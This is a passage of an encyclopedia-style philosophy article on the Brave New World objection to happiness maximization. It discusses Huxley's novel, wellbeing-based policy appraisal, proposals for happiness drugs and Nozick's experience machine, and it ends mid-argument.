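# Engineered contentment and the Brave New World objection to happiness maximization

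## Huxley's World State and the argument against maximizing happiness

The Brave New World objection is an argument in moral and political philosophy against happiness maximization, the view that an authority should choose whatever policy produces the greatest total happiness. If that view were right, a government that could make people happiest by drugging them, or by conditioning them from birth, ought to do so. Most people think it ought not to, and they conclude that the view is wrong. The objection is named after Huxley's (1932) novel *Brave New World*, in which a world government keeps almost everyone content by such means. The government relies on engineered contentment, which is happiness produced by acting directly on people's brains, desires or beliefs instead of on the conditions of their lives.

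The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven defends happiness as a public aim. In *The greatest happiness principle* (2004), he lists among the standard complaints that this aim would justify genetic manipulation, mind-control and dictatorship. He says most of these qualms appear in Huxley's novel.

### How the World State keeps people content

The story takes place in London in the year 632 "After Ford", counted from the introduction of the Model T. The World State starts conditioning people before birth. Technicians fertilize eggs in glass, grow the embryos in bottles on a slow conveyor for 267 days, and assign each one to a caste, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons. They make lower-caste eggs bud, so one egg can yield up to ninety-six identical workers. The lower the caste, the less oxygen the embryo gets, which damages the brain first. Embryos bound for the tropics pass through cool tunnels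 where hard X-rays make them uncomfortable, so they come out with a horror of cold. The director of the hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards picture books and bowls of roses, then set off sirens and send an electric shock through the floor. Two hundred repetitions fix the aversion for life. The state turns Deltas against books because reading might undo the rest of their conditioning, and against roses for commercial reasons. A love of nature costs nothing and keeps no factory busy, so the state teaches the masses to hate the countryside and to love sports that need elaborate equipment.

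The World State then teaches children in their sleep. Beta children hear whispers from loudspeakers under their pillows that they are glad to be Betas, 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. In Huxley's third chapter, Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha who specializes in the technique, calculates that another slogan becomes a truth after 62,400 repetitions, played a hundred times a night, three nights a week, for four years.

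Adults need less attention. The lower castes work seven and a half hours a day at tasks that suit them. Afterwards they have promiscuous sex, which the state encourages, and watch "feelies", films they can smell, and can feel by holding metal knobs on their seats. Soma, the state's mood drug, relieves any remaining unhappiness. Workers collect four half-gramme tablets at the end of a shift and six on Saturdays. Everyone must also take a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenalin to produce the physical effects of fear and rage without any cause for either. The Controllers require it because they have found that people need strong feeling for their health.

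Soma is harmless at ordinary doses but can kill at high ones. Readers often remember only the harmlessness, and Nicol (2007), in *Brave New World at 75*, calls it a dream drug without side effects. Linda, a woman who returns to London after years outside the World State, takes as much as twenty grammes a day, and her doctor expects it to paralyse her breathing within a month or two. He lets her have it anyway, arguing that the drug may shorten her life by some years but that each dose gives her immeasurable stretches of time outside time.

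The World State seems to maximize happiness only in part. Its motto is "Community, Identity, Stability", though Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, does sometimes reason as a maximizer would. He describes a trial in which the Controllers put all of Ireland on a four-hour day. People grew restless and took more soma, so the Controllers kept the longer day for the workers' own sake. In another trial they settled Cyprus with only Alphas, twenty-two thousand of them. Within six years a civil war had killed nineteen thousand, and Mond infers that a stable population needs eight-ninths of its members in the lower castes, where he thinks people are happier anyway. But the shocks that turn Deltas against roses serve the factories. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, reads the regime as the rule of economists, who want a stable mass of people with few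 and similar tastes because that suits industry. On that reading contentment is a means, and a defender of happiness maximization can fairly disown the World State. This does not help the defender much, because the same objection can be raised against an imagined state that drops the conditioning against roses and the propaganda for new clothes and does all the rest for happiness alone.

### The Controller and the Savage

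The novel's argument culminates in a conversation between Mond and John, Linda's son, whom Londoners call the Savage. John grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, where he got his education from Shakespeare, and Bernard brought him and his mother to London. After Linda dies, John throws a batch of soma rations out of a window and is brought before Mond.

Mond concedes nearly everything to the Savage. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but says it had to be given up for stability, as did science, apart from useful techniques. Mond himself was a good physicist who gave up physics to become a Controller. He thinks there quite probably is a God and keeps a Bible locked in a safe. Earlier in the book, he bans a brilliant biology paper because it might lead the higher castes to believe that life has a purpose beyond wellbeing, such as enlarging knowledge, though he thinks this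 is quite possibly true.

Mond does not accept that any of this counts against the arrangement. When John says that pleasure has degraded people, Mond asks what position they have been degraded from. He says that the happy, hard-working consumer is perfect by the state's standard, and that one has to stick to one set of postulates. John answers with a line from Shakespeare to the effect that a thing's value does not depend only on somebody's prizing it. Mond says that this is going rather far. This exchange is the philosophical centre of the scene because John needs a standard by which a contented life can still be bad, and he can support one only with a quotation.

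So John simply demands God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin instead of comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond adds that this right would also include old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid and unspeakable pain. After a long silence, John says, "I claim them all."

John's exchange with Mond works very well as drama, but its argument is loaded. A person can want poetry without wanting typhoid, and the only real support for the claim that the two come together is Mond's remark that tragedies require social instability. Huxley came to see something like this problem. In a later foreword, he wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving John only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia and a primitive life in a village. His last novel, *Island*, describes a society that is neither. John also claims a *right* to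 be unhappy, which is different from wanting to be unhappy. Someone can want the right to refuse a drug and hope never to have reason to use it. John does not separate the two. He goes to live alone in an abandoned lighthouse, where he whips himself and finally kills himself.

### Happiness maximization as its advocates state it

The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve have set out the view in a form that officials can use. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, trace it to the eighteenth-century philosophers Francis Hutcheson and Jeremy Bentham, and write it as a sum:

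S = Σᵢ Wᵢ

Here S is social welfare, Wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and the sum runs over the whole population. Everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and S must rise whenever one person's wellbeing rises and nobody else's falls. Since most policies take effect over years, the test for a policy adds up the change it makes to each person's wellbeing in each year t, with a small discount δ for the uncertainty of the future:

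ΔS = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ ΔWᵢₜ

If ΔS is positive, the change is an improvement. At 1.5% a year, the official British rate for this kind of discounting, a gain fifty years from now counts for a little under half as much as the same gain today.

Wellbeing can be counted in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-years. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines a WELLBY as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. British officials can convert WELLBYs into money, and a government paper, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, recommends a range of values for each one, with a central value of £13,000. The low end is based on the value the Treasury already places on a year of life in good health, and the high end on estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The approach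 is current policy, though the policy is to consider wellbeing, which is much less than maximizing it. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that a February update to the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing.

What W stands for matters. *Felt happiness* is how pleasant a person's experience is while it lasts. *Life satisfaction* is the person's own rating of their life as a whole. *Wellbeing*, as most philosophers use the word, is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and they disagree about what that is. One answer is *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, so it doesn't by itself settle what a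 government may do. An official could also maximize life satisfaction without being a hedonist, perhaps because surveys can measure it.

Soma works on felt happiness. Someone who takes a gramme every evening might feel splendid and still, on a sober morning, rate her life four out of ten. Sleep-teaching affects that rating much more directly. A Beta who has heard thousands of times that she is glad to be a Beta will presumably give her life a high score and mean it. So a government that counts WELLBYs has, if anything, more reason to be interested in conditioning than in drugs.

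Layard and De Neve use "wellbeing" for how people feel about their lives, and they hold that the ultimate test of a society is how happy its people are, "irrespective of how they became so". That clause is enough to expose their view to the Brave New World objection. Giving more weight to the unhappy, as two other versions they discuss do, doesn't avoid it. In one, an extra point of wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone who has little, and in the other, which follows the philosopher John Rawls, only the worst-off person counts. A drug that lifts everybody by a point scores well on either version, and one that works best on the miserable scores even better.

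### The argument in steps

The objection can now take a stricter form.

1. An authority should do whatever produces the most happiness.
2. Some programme of drugs, conditioning or pleasure technology would produce more happiness than any alternative.
3. So the authority should adopt that programme.
4. The authority should not adopt it.

Therefore (1) is false.

Steps (1) and (2) entail (3), and (3) contradicts (4), so anyone who wants to keep (1) has to give up either (2) or (4).

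The support for (4) comes mostly from readers' reactions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell examined his own in a review titled "We Don't Want to Be Happy", which Nicol quotes. He had tried hard to think that Huxley's well-regulated world would be an improvement on the real one. At moments he could make himself think it, but never feel it, and he suspected that people value happiness less than they suppose. The economist Henry Hazlitt, another early reader, disagreed. He allowed that an ideal state might need a little suffering and irrationality, but remarked that the world has probably never been short of either.

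Readers' revulsion at the World State is evidence of something, but the novel makes it hard to tell what. The World State has castes, censorship, stunted embryos and rulers whom nobody can remove, and a reader may be recoiling from any of these. Some of the disgust may even be snobbery. Farrell shows that Huxley thought eugenics and control by an elite were necessary to save civilization, and that his real contempt was for pandering to the masses. To test (4) fairly, one would have to remove the castes, the censorship and the vulgar films, and see whether induced happiness alone still seems wrong.

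The main replies part company over which step to attack.

- One can accept (3) and reject (4): if the drug were really safe, the authority should supply it, and the horror is a prejudice. Layard and De Neve lean this way about soma.
- One can deny (2), on the ground that induced happiness would fade or do harm, so that no such programme would in fact produce the most happiness. This protects (1) only while the facts hold. If someone invented a programme that did last, (1) would require it.
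- One can narrow the word "happiness" in (1), so that only happiness of the right kind counts, for instance happiness that is informed or that fits the person's real life. Soma then produces little of what the authority is supposed to maximize, and (2) fails for a different reason.
- One can add other goods to (1), such as knowledge, friendship or achievement. This concedes that the objection succeeds against (1) as it stands.
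- Or one can object to the authority. On this reply the programme is wrong because a government imposes it, and not because of the happiness it brings.

That last reply shows how little the argument proves. Step (1) combines a claim about what is good, a claim that one should produce as much of it as possible, and a claim about who should produce it. If (1) is false, at least one of these claims is false, but the argument does not show which. A hedonist could accept the whole objection, agree that no government should hand out soma, and still believe that only pleasure makes a life go well. The many people who take *Brave New World* to have shown that happiness is the wrong aim therefore need a further argument.

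### A drug on the government's budget

Putting the case through an ordinary spending appraisal makes it seem less remote. The numbers below are invented, except for the £13,000 value of a WELLBY.

Suppose a safe drug raises life satisfaction by one point for as long as a person takes it. It is suitable for 40 million people and costs £500 per person per year, so treating all of them would cost £20 billion a year. The same money could instead fund a social programme, perhaps offering talking therapy and help for lonely people, that produces wellbeing at £3,000 per WELLBY. Assume the programme could expand to use the whole budget at that price.

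| For £20 billion a year | Drug | Social programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per WELLBY | £500 | £3,000 |
| WELLBYs | 40 million | 6.7 million |
| Value at £13,000 each | £520 billion | £87 billion |
| Benefit per £1 spent | £26 | £4.33 |

Both options are worth far more than they cost, but an official with £20 billion and a cost-benefit rule will choose the drug. The therapists would need £120 billion to produce the same benefit. Even if the drug's effect fell from one point to a sixth of a point, it would still match therapy. The official doesn't have to ask why people feel better, because ΔW is the same whether it comes from a friend or from a tablet.

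By the same arithmetic, a drug can do considerable harm and still count as a benefit. Suppose it raises a woman's rating of her life from 7 to 8 but shortens her life. If a year at 8 is worth 8 WELLBYs, a year at 7 is worth 7 and a year of being dead is worth 0, the drug still increases her total as long as it removes less than an eighth of her remaining years (leaving aside its price and any discounting). With forty years to go, she could lose almost five. For someone it raises from 2 to 3, the limit is a third. Linda's doctor reasons in much this way, though without numbers, when he gives her soma.

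An advocate can reply that real appraisals consider more than wellbeing, as British guidance asks officials to do. But then those other considerations are what rule out the drug, and the advocate has to say what they are.

### Drugs, conditioning and simulated worlds

Huxley's World State uses several techniques to keep people content, and critics often treat them as a single case. The techniques act on different parts of a person, so a reply to an objection about one may not answer an objection about another.

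A drug changes a person's mood but leaves her desires and her picture of the world more or less as they were, and she can stop taking it and compare. She can also refuse it, as Bernard Marx does when a colleague presses a gramme of soma on him. An appeal to choice therefore easily answers the objection to soma, since the state could license the drug and let adults decide. Worries about side effects and tolerance also apply mainly to the drug version of the case.

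Conditioning shapes what people want before they can agree or refuse. Mond boasts that his citizens get what they want and never want what they can't get, and this is apparently true of the Epsilons, who like their work. A critic can't easily object on the grounds of choice, since the state overrode no earlier wishes of theirs and frustrates none of their present ones. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants will have the same difficulty saying what is wrong with theirs. Every parent shapes a child's desires without consent, so a critic who objects to conditioning for that reason must explain where upbringing ends and conditioning begins. Layard and De Neve's formula doesn't rule out conditioning either. It leaves out a policy's effect on the number of people born but counts its effect on what those people are like, so a hatchery that produced contented Epsilons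 instead of restless Alphas would raise WELLBYs per person.

A simulated world changes what people experience and may change what they believe. The feelies are a crude version, since the audience knows it is in a cinema. The pure version is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. A natural objection to the machine is that its user's happiness rests on an illusion, as when she thinks she has written a novel but has not. That objection hardly applies to the Epsilon who correctly believes that he operates a lift, or to the patient who takes a tablet each night knowing exactly what it is.

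## The view that a safe happiness drug would be welcome

Some people who defend happiness as a public aim see nothing wrong with a patient taking a happiness tablet every night, as long as it does her no harm. They accept that a government that cared only about happiness would want people to have such a drug, and they think the government would be right.

In his 2005 book *Happiness*, Richard Layard partly supported the view that a safe happiness drug would be welcome. *Just don't call it paternalism*, a 2005 review in Prospect, quotes his prediction that, if such a drug were found and did no harm, "most of us will sometimes use it", and accuses him of equivocating. The accusation is fair, because his prediction leaves open whether a government should supply the drug.

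Even the prediction is doubtful. Frey (2018), in *What About a Happiness Pill?*, describes a survey that asked Australians whether they would ever take a legal, over-the-counter drug that made them feel happy and had no side effects. Three quarters said they would not. People may be wrong about what they would do, however. Walker (2011), in *Happy-people-pills for all*, remarks that if surveys about new technologies were reliable, fewer than one person in twenty would now be using email or a microwave oven. Frey also points out that very few people go without alcohol, tobacco, tea and coffee, which he counts as substances people use to feel better.

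In their 2023 textbook, Layard and De Neve make a similar observation about soma. Most people in history, they say, have used alcohol or something like it to improve their mood, and the trouble has always been the side effects. Without those, it "may be hard to object". Their point has some force against anyone who drinks wine but thinks that chemically caused pleasure is bad in itself. But a glass of wine in the evening leaves the rest of life much as it was, so a person can approve of it without approving of a drug that supplies most of her happiness.

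Layard and De Neve also reverse the experience machine thought experiment. They imagine someone who is already having a lovely time in the machine and whose alternative is real solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell. Presumably almost everyone would stay in the machine. It follows that contact with reality doesn't outweigh everything else, but it could still matter a good deal, since someone who cared about both reality and happiness would also avoid the cell. The example changes both the starting point and the quality of the real life, and later experiments with reversed machines have tried to separate the two.

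One objection is that a government aiming to maximize happiness would interfere too much. Layard and De Neve reply that freedom matters greatly to wellbeing, so such a government would offer opportunities that people could take or leave. Presumably it would offer the drug on the same terms. This safeguard depends on people continuing to need freedom to be happy, and a good enough drug might remove that need.

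### Walker's happy-people-pills

Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, argues that governments should pay to develop a safe happiness drug. He starts from the biology of unusually happy people.

Walker uses "happiness" to mean a tendency to positive moods and emotions such as joy, interest and contentment, which is closer to felt happiness than to life satisfaction. He cites studies published between 1992 and 2007 that estimate happiness is 50% to 80% heritable. Much of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins raised in different families share their genes but much less of their surroundings, so if they are about equally happy, their genes are a likely reason. The psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen found that the happiness of a person's identical twin, even ten years earlier, predicts that person's own happiness far better than education, income or status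 does. Lykken also argued that the lower estimates are too low, because measuring happiness only once picks up passing moods along with a person's lasting level. Walker thinks genes are the largest single influence on happiness whichever estimate is right.

He compares happiness with height, in that most people are near the middle of the range and a few are at the ends. Those at the top are the *hyperthymic*, people born with an unusually cheerful disposition. His example is a woman whose husband had died of cancer and who had lost her job, all within a year. She went to the psychiatrist Richard Friedman for advice about her son, who was taking his father's death badly. She was sad herself, but still upbeat and full of energy, and she told Friedman that she had been "happy for no good reason" all her life.

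Walker wants to put what she has into a pill. His short-term plan is to find out whether existing antidepressants lift the mood of healthy people, which a few trials have begun to examine. The longer plan has four stages:

1. Use a standard questionnaire on mood to pick out the happiest people, perhaps the top 5, 7 or 10%.
2. Sequence their genomes and measure their brain chemistry, and do the same for a comparison group.
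3. Search for the differences.
4. Design a drug that reproduces the ones that matter.

Researchers already look for treatments for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia in this way, and Walker bases his budget on an estimate for Alzheimer's. A former head of Alzheimer's research at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that a billion dollars a year for ten years could conquer the disease. Walker takes ten billion dollars as the most that happy-people-pills would cost to develop. The article that gave the estimate set 2020 as the target date for preventing Alzheimer's, which passed without success, so Walker's ceiling looks optimistic.

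The next part of the argument is a reply to *Brave New World*. As Walker reads it, the novel offers a choice between a world with art, science, friendship and a lot of unhappiness, and a world that has given these up for soma. He thinks the choice is a false one. Soma lifts the mood in small doses but sedates in larger ones and causes hallucinations in very large ones, and his pills would have only the first effect. He also cites evidence that happiness helps people to achieve things. The psychologists Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener reviewed 225 papers of three kinds:

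- Some compared happy and unhappy people at one time.
- Others followed people over time, to see whether those who started out happier did better later.
- In laboratory studies, researchers raised people's mood for a short while and watched what they did.

The reviewers concluded that happiness leads to better jobs, higher incomes, more and better friendships, more help for others, and better health, and that some of these things also lead to happiness. The average correlation with happiness was 0.27 for both success at work and relationships, and 0.32 for health.

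If that is right, Walker argues, people can welcome the pill whatever they think makes a life good. Those who believe that only happiness matters get more of it. Perfectionists, who think a good life consists of developing human abilities, get more achievement. Pluralists, who value both, get more of each.

The last argument is political. Walker says that if governments have a duty to promote wellbeing, they should develop the pill, because nothing else would do as much for the money. Ten billion dollars would pay for about half of one per cent of one year of American health care. Canada advertised the benefits of exercise for more than thirty years, yet Canadians still exercise about as much as Americans. But a pill needs to be invented only once, and would then be cheap. The price of Prozac fell from three dollars or more a pill to about twenty cents after its patent ran out.

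Walker has a separate argument for people who don't think governments have any such duty. He argues that it would be unjust for a government to ban psychologists from coaching healthy people to be happier, unless it could show that the coaching did harm. He thinks the same is true of the pill, so governments must at least not block it. Unlike the usual case for legalizing drugs, his argument doesn't rely on the claim that adults may harm themselves if they like, so it should appeal even to people who accept some paternalism. A paper on "bio-happiness" from IEET makes a similarly modest case that competent adults should be able to use such treatments, as they can the internet, and that nobody should force them to.

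Neither argument leads to anything like the World State. Walker wants people to be able to buy the pill, but he thinks it would be wrong to slip one into somebody's food. Step (3) of the objection may require more than this, because if some people refused a pill that would make them happier, an authority that cared only about total happiness would have a reason to override them.

### What heritability leaves open

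Walker needs the pill to be possible, and high heritability does not show that it is. Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variation in happiness that goes with genetic differences ÷ total variation in happiness

The heritability figure describes differences within a particular population under its current conditions. If a country gave all its children much the same upbringing, heritability there would rise even though nobody's genes had changed. A figure of 80% does not mean that genes produce 80% of any one person's happiness.

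The ratio also doesn't show how the genes work. Some may act on mood through brain chemistry, which a drug could perhaps copy. Others may work through the outside world, for instance by making people good-looking, so that others treat them kindly. In that case, the happy person's brain might contain nothing useful for a drug to copy. Walker's own comparison with height illustrates the problem, since height is highly heritable but no pill makes a short adult tall. A drug can also improve mood whether or not happiness is heritable, as alcohol does.

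Walker admits that nobody can guarantee success, but he is less careful about safety. He says there is no reason to expect addicts or "unproductive zombies", because the pills would by definition mimic the biology of hyperthymic people, who are neither. But defining the pills this way doesn't make them safe. The brain of someone who has been cheerful since birth developed that way over decades, and a drug started at forty may have quite different effects.

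Friedman's patient does support a more limited conclusion. Nobody thinks her cheerfulness is a defect that doctors should correct, or that she would be better off if her husband's death had crushed her. Critics can say that the source of happiness matters, but they then have to explain why a temperament that is good for her when it comes from her genes would be bad for someone who got it from a pill. This seems to be the best argument on Walker's side, and it doesn't depend on any figure for heritability.

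### Happiness and success

The evidence on achievement is better than the evidence that a pill is possible, but it concerns people who were already happy. Walker assumes in a footnote that no third factor explains the correlations. That is a large assumption, because something like an outgoing temperament might make people both happier and better at getting jobs. The studies over time and in the laboratory help address this problem, but the laboratory studies raised mood only briefly, and a pill would have to raise it for years.

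The effects are also fairly small. With a correlation of 0.27, happiness is associated with about 7% of the variance in success at work (0.27 squared). Suppose the whole correlation were causal and both happiness and success followed bell curves. A pill that moved an average person to the edge of the happiest 5 or 10% would then raise her success at work from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 64th and the 67th. That would be worth the price of a generic drug. But some of this gain, unlike better friendships and better health, would disappear if everybody took the pill, since a cheerful applicant may get the job partly because the other applicants are gloomier.

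The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas found in 2007 that the very happiest people do not do best on every outcome. Walker replies that this would at worst be a reason to raise people to the second-highest level of happiness instead of the highest. Most people would still gain. This is a reasonable defence of the pill, but Walker plans to copy the happiest 5 or 10%, who may include the people whose advantage is in doubt.

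Frey's more basic worry about work is that people who get all their happiness from a pill would no longer need to work for it, and so would work only at what they enjoyed. There might be plenty of art, but not enough people to build houses or clean toilets. In the same chapter, he accepts that happier people do better at their jobs. The two claims are compatible only if, unlike ordinary happiness, the pill's happiness is unaffected by anything a person does. The philosopher David Pearce has most to say about whether a happiness drug must work like that.

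### Pearce's higher baseline

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto, Pearce (1995) calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be a precisely dateable event. Five years later he wrote a reply to Huxley, now in his essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). He complains there that people who hear of any plan for chemical happiness say "It's Brave New World!" and stop thinking, and he blames the novel for delaying research and frightening unhappy people away from treatment.

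Pearce thinks soma is a poor drug. It makes people high, but he likens it to an opiate or a tranquillizer without the hangover. Its users gain no insight and no sympathy for others, and after half a gramme Lenina, Bernard's companion on the reservation, can sit through a lecture "thinking of nothing at all". Nor are the citizens very happy. Bernard is chronically discontented, and his friend Helmholtz Watson, who writes propaganda, feels he is capable of something better. Toddlers suffer in the nursery, and adults would not need soma if the World State had abolished unhappiness. Pearce also asks why a society so skilled at producing contentment could not make Alphas content with menial jobs, and why it doesn't build robots to do the work.

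All this makes the novel a bad guide to the happiest possible society. It doesn't answer the objection, because a government that maximized happiness would only have to replace soma with something better. But Pearce wants that replacement, and thinks readers who saw it properly would want it too. Walker's later chapter, *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013), goes further and argues that once the stunted embryos and the sleep-teaching are gone, it isn't clear what the objector wants us to imagine. That seems too strong, because it is quite easy to imagine a country much like present-day Britain with a cheap and effective happiness tablet in every chemist's shop.

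Pearce's own proposal depends on a distinction between raising people's ordinary level of mood and making them blissful all the time. One way to put it is to treat a person's mood at any moment as the sum of two parts:

mood = baseline + response to events

Pearce wants to raise people's baseline mood while keeping their moods responsive to events. On a scale from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, losing her job might now take a woman to −3, and a visit from a friend might take her to +3. If her baseline were six points higher, the same events would take her to +3 and +9. She would still prefer the visit by six points, so she would still have a reason to see her friends and keep her job. Pearce calls this arrangement "gradients" of bliss. Under uniform bliss, both events would put her at +10, and she could no longer tell from her mood how her life was going. Pearce rejects permanent electrical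 stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, at least for now, because it would produce uniform bliss. People would stop responding to the world and would not want to raise children.

This answers Frey's worry about work, if the proposal is feasible. People would still feel better working than idle, but they would feel better than they do now in both cases. Pearce assumes, though, that people are motivated by the difference between two moods. Bad feelings may motivate people partly because they are unpleasant in themselves. A woman who feels quite cheerful after losing her job might look for another with less urgency, even if a new job would make her much more cheerful. To show that this needn't happen, Pearce cites hyperthymic people, who he says are energetic and respond appropriately to events. But he also notes that being born unable to feel pain puts people's lives in danger, which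 suggests that bad feelings can give people information they need.

Pearce made similar points more recently in an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025). He says a higher baseline would not oblige anyone to change their values, relationships or preferences, and compares it to waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. He wants scientists to study very happy people systematically for "non-obvious pitfalls". But he adds that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that in practice the change will transform life beyond anyone's imagination. Later in the interview he says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", which may trouble readers who found the homely story reassuring.

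Pearce expects happiness to come mainly from genetic engineering, with drugs as a stopgap. In posts on his website, HedWeb (2026), he names about a dozen genes whose modification could make unpleasant experience trivial. He concedes "huge challenges". Many genes contribute to mood, each also affects other things, and their effects depend on development and surroundings. The same posts quote a *Nature* news report of June 2026 on the first precise editing of human embryos, which it describes as far from ready for the clinic. Pearce's happy civilization, like Walker's pill, is still a proposal for research.

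People with a higher baseline mood might put up with bad government. McCormick's *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce, argues that unhappy people often lead social change because they are the ones who feel the injustice. McCormick also doubts that the poor would get the technology. Pearce argues on HedWeb that low mood makes people submit, and that better mood would leave a ruling elite less able to exploit them. Walker cites survey research in which happy people were not necessarily satisfied with politics. Pearce and Walker may well be right about energetic, hyperthymic happiness, but McCormick's point holds for soma, and a government choosing between soma and a drug that produced hyperthymic happiness might prefer soma for that reason.

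### Whether happiness is still the only aim

Walker and Pearce make a respectable case for a happiness drug. Neither of them thereby defends happiness maximization.

Suppose there are two pills whose effects last a lifetime. Pill A raises everyone's happiness by two points and makes them slightly better workers and friends. Pill B raises it by three points but leaves them with no interest in work or friendship, while machines keep them fed and healthy. An authority that cared only about happiness would have to choose pill B. Walker's evidence on achievement supports choosing pill A over no pill, but not over pill B. Someone who prefers A to B must think that work and friendship have value apart from the happiness they bring, and so must reject step (1) of the objection, the claim that an authority should do whatever produces the most happiness.

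A maximizer can reply that pill B is unrealistic, because people without friends or projects would end up less happy. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and a better pill could make it false. The finding by Oishi, Diener and Lucas suggests a more realistic version of the same conflict. Walker advises stopping at the second-highest level of happiness if people achieve more there than at the highest. A strict maximizer would choose the highest level, unless the lost achievement eventually reduced happiness by more than the last step added.

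Walker sets out to avoid the old dispute over what makes a life good, and he openly says that people who think only happiness matters should choose Huxley's world over the real one. He observes that Mond is not one of these people, since Mond admits the value of what he has given up.

Pearce is even further from happiness maximization. He is a negative utilitarian, and told Joy that all that ultimately matters is preventing and abolishing experience below neutral. He values great happiness because it rules out boredom and disappointment. He prefers raising people's baseline happiness to maximizing happiness, partly because a raised baseline preserves critical judgement and social responsibility, and partly because people with different religions and ideals could all accept it. In his view, a strict maximizer would have to destroy even a blissful civilization if the same matter could yield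 more pleasure in another form.

That leaves mainly Layard and De Neve to defend happiness as the only test. They criticize John Stuart Mill for ranking poetry above pushpin, a simple game, regardless of how much pleasure each gives. They say this confuses means with ends. In their view, a sense of purpose is good because people who have one are happier. By that standard, pill B is the better pill. It also has no side effects, if a side effect is something that makes people less happy. But it is much easier to object to than the harmless drug they had in mind.

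## The view that a good life needs more than happiness

Someone who prefers pill A to pill B cares about work and friendship for more than the happiness they bring. But she may care only about the experience of them, such as the absorption of a hard job or the warmth of old friends. To test whether anything beyond experience matters to her, we have to let her keep those experiences and take away only the job and the friends, as Nozick's experience machine does.

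### Nozick's three machines

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), just after asking whether an animal's felt experiences are all that limits what people may do to it. Edmonds (2025) notes in *Thought experiment 8* that Woody Allen's film *Sleeper* came out around the time Nozick was sending off his manuscript. The film features an "Orgasmatron", which offers much less than Nozick's machine.

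In the passage, headed *The Experience Machine*, neuropsychologists stimulate the user's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She plugs in for life, but every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her next experiences from a large library. While plugged in, she believes it is all really happening. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick dismisses any distress she might feel just before plugging in, since a few bad moments hardly count against a lifetime of bliss.

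Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. One is that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Often they want the experience only because they first wanted to do the thing. He asks why they want to do it but doesn't answer.

Another reason is that people want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick calls someone who has spent years in the tank "an indeterminate blob". In his view there is no answer to whether such a person is brave, kind or witty, so plugging in is a kind of suicide. This seems exaggerated. A woman who was kind before she plugged in may go on being kind to the people she seems to meet, and it would be odd to say that she has no character because those people aren't real. Nozick's claim is more plausible if the programme determines her behaviour as well as her surroundings.

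His last reason is that the machine limits people to a man-made world, with nothing deeper than what people can construct. He thinks many people want to stay open to something deeper, and that this explains why arguments about psychoactive drugs are so fierce. Critics see the drugs as small experience machines, while enthusiasts see them as a route to a deeper reality. Pearce's complaint that soma brings no insight is part of the same dispute.

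Nozick then imagines machines that supply what the tank lacks. A *transformation machine* turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be, as long as they remain themselves. He is sure that nobody would improve themselves this way and then climb into the tank. He concludes that people must care about something besides their experiences and their character. They may want to make a difference to the world, so he imagines a *result machine*, which produces whatever results its user would have produced and contributes her share to any joint effort. Nozick still finds something missing. He is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", when people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

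The result machine is the least convincing of Nozick's three machines, because he doesn't say how much a person loses if she has the right character and gets the right results. Many people would happily let a machine cure malaria for them. Nozick also says little against using the transformation machine by itself. Walker's pill, which would change a person's temperament and leave her in the real world, is a modest version of that machine.

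Nozick revised the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). Friendly beings from another galaxy now provide the machines, the user forgets having plugged in, and a random device can add some uncertainty to her life. He also specifies that the question is whether a lifetime on the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He does not object to a short visit, which might teach people something or give them pleasures that are acceptable in limited doses.

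The later version adds a case without a machine. Few parents would wish their children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the children never detected: critics who only pretended to admire their work, an unfaithful partner, and children of their own who secretly detested them. Nozick also imagines everyone floating in the same tank and sharing one illusion, which he finds less objectionable but still objectionable.

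He also argues against counting only total happiness. Most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the totals were equal, and would give up a little happiness to have the rising one. Layard and De Neve's sum cannot reflect this preference, and their discounting of later years favors the declining life. Suppose one woman's rating of her life rises evenly from 4 to 8 over forty years, and another's falls evenly from 8 to 4. The totals are equal before discounting, but at a discount rate of 1.5% a year the declining life scores about 7% more. A hedonist could perhaps answer this argument by giving weight to the order in which happiness comes, so it is a stronger objection to the sum than to hedonism.

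### From refusal to value

Even if everyone refused the machine, it would not follow at once that happiness is only one of the things that are good for people. The argument needs at least these premises:

1. If only how life feels from the inside were good for people, life in the machine would be the best life open to almost anyone.
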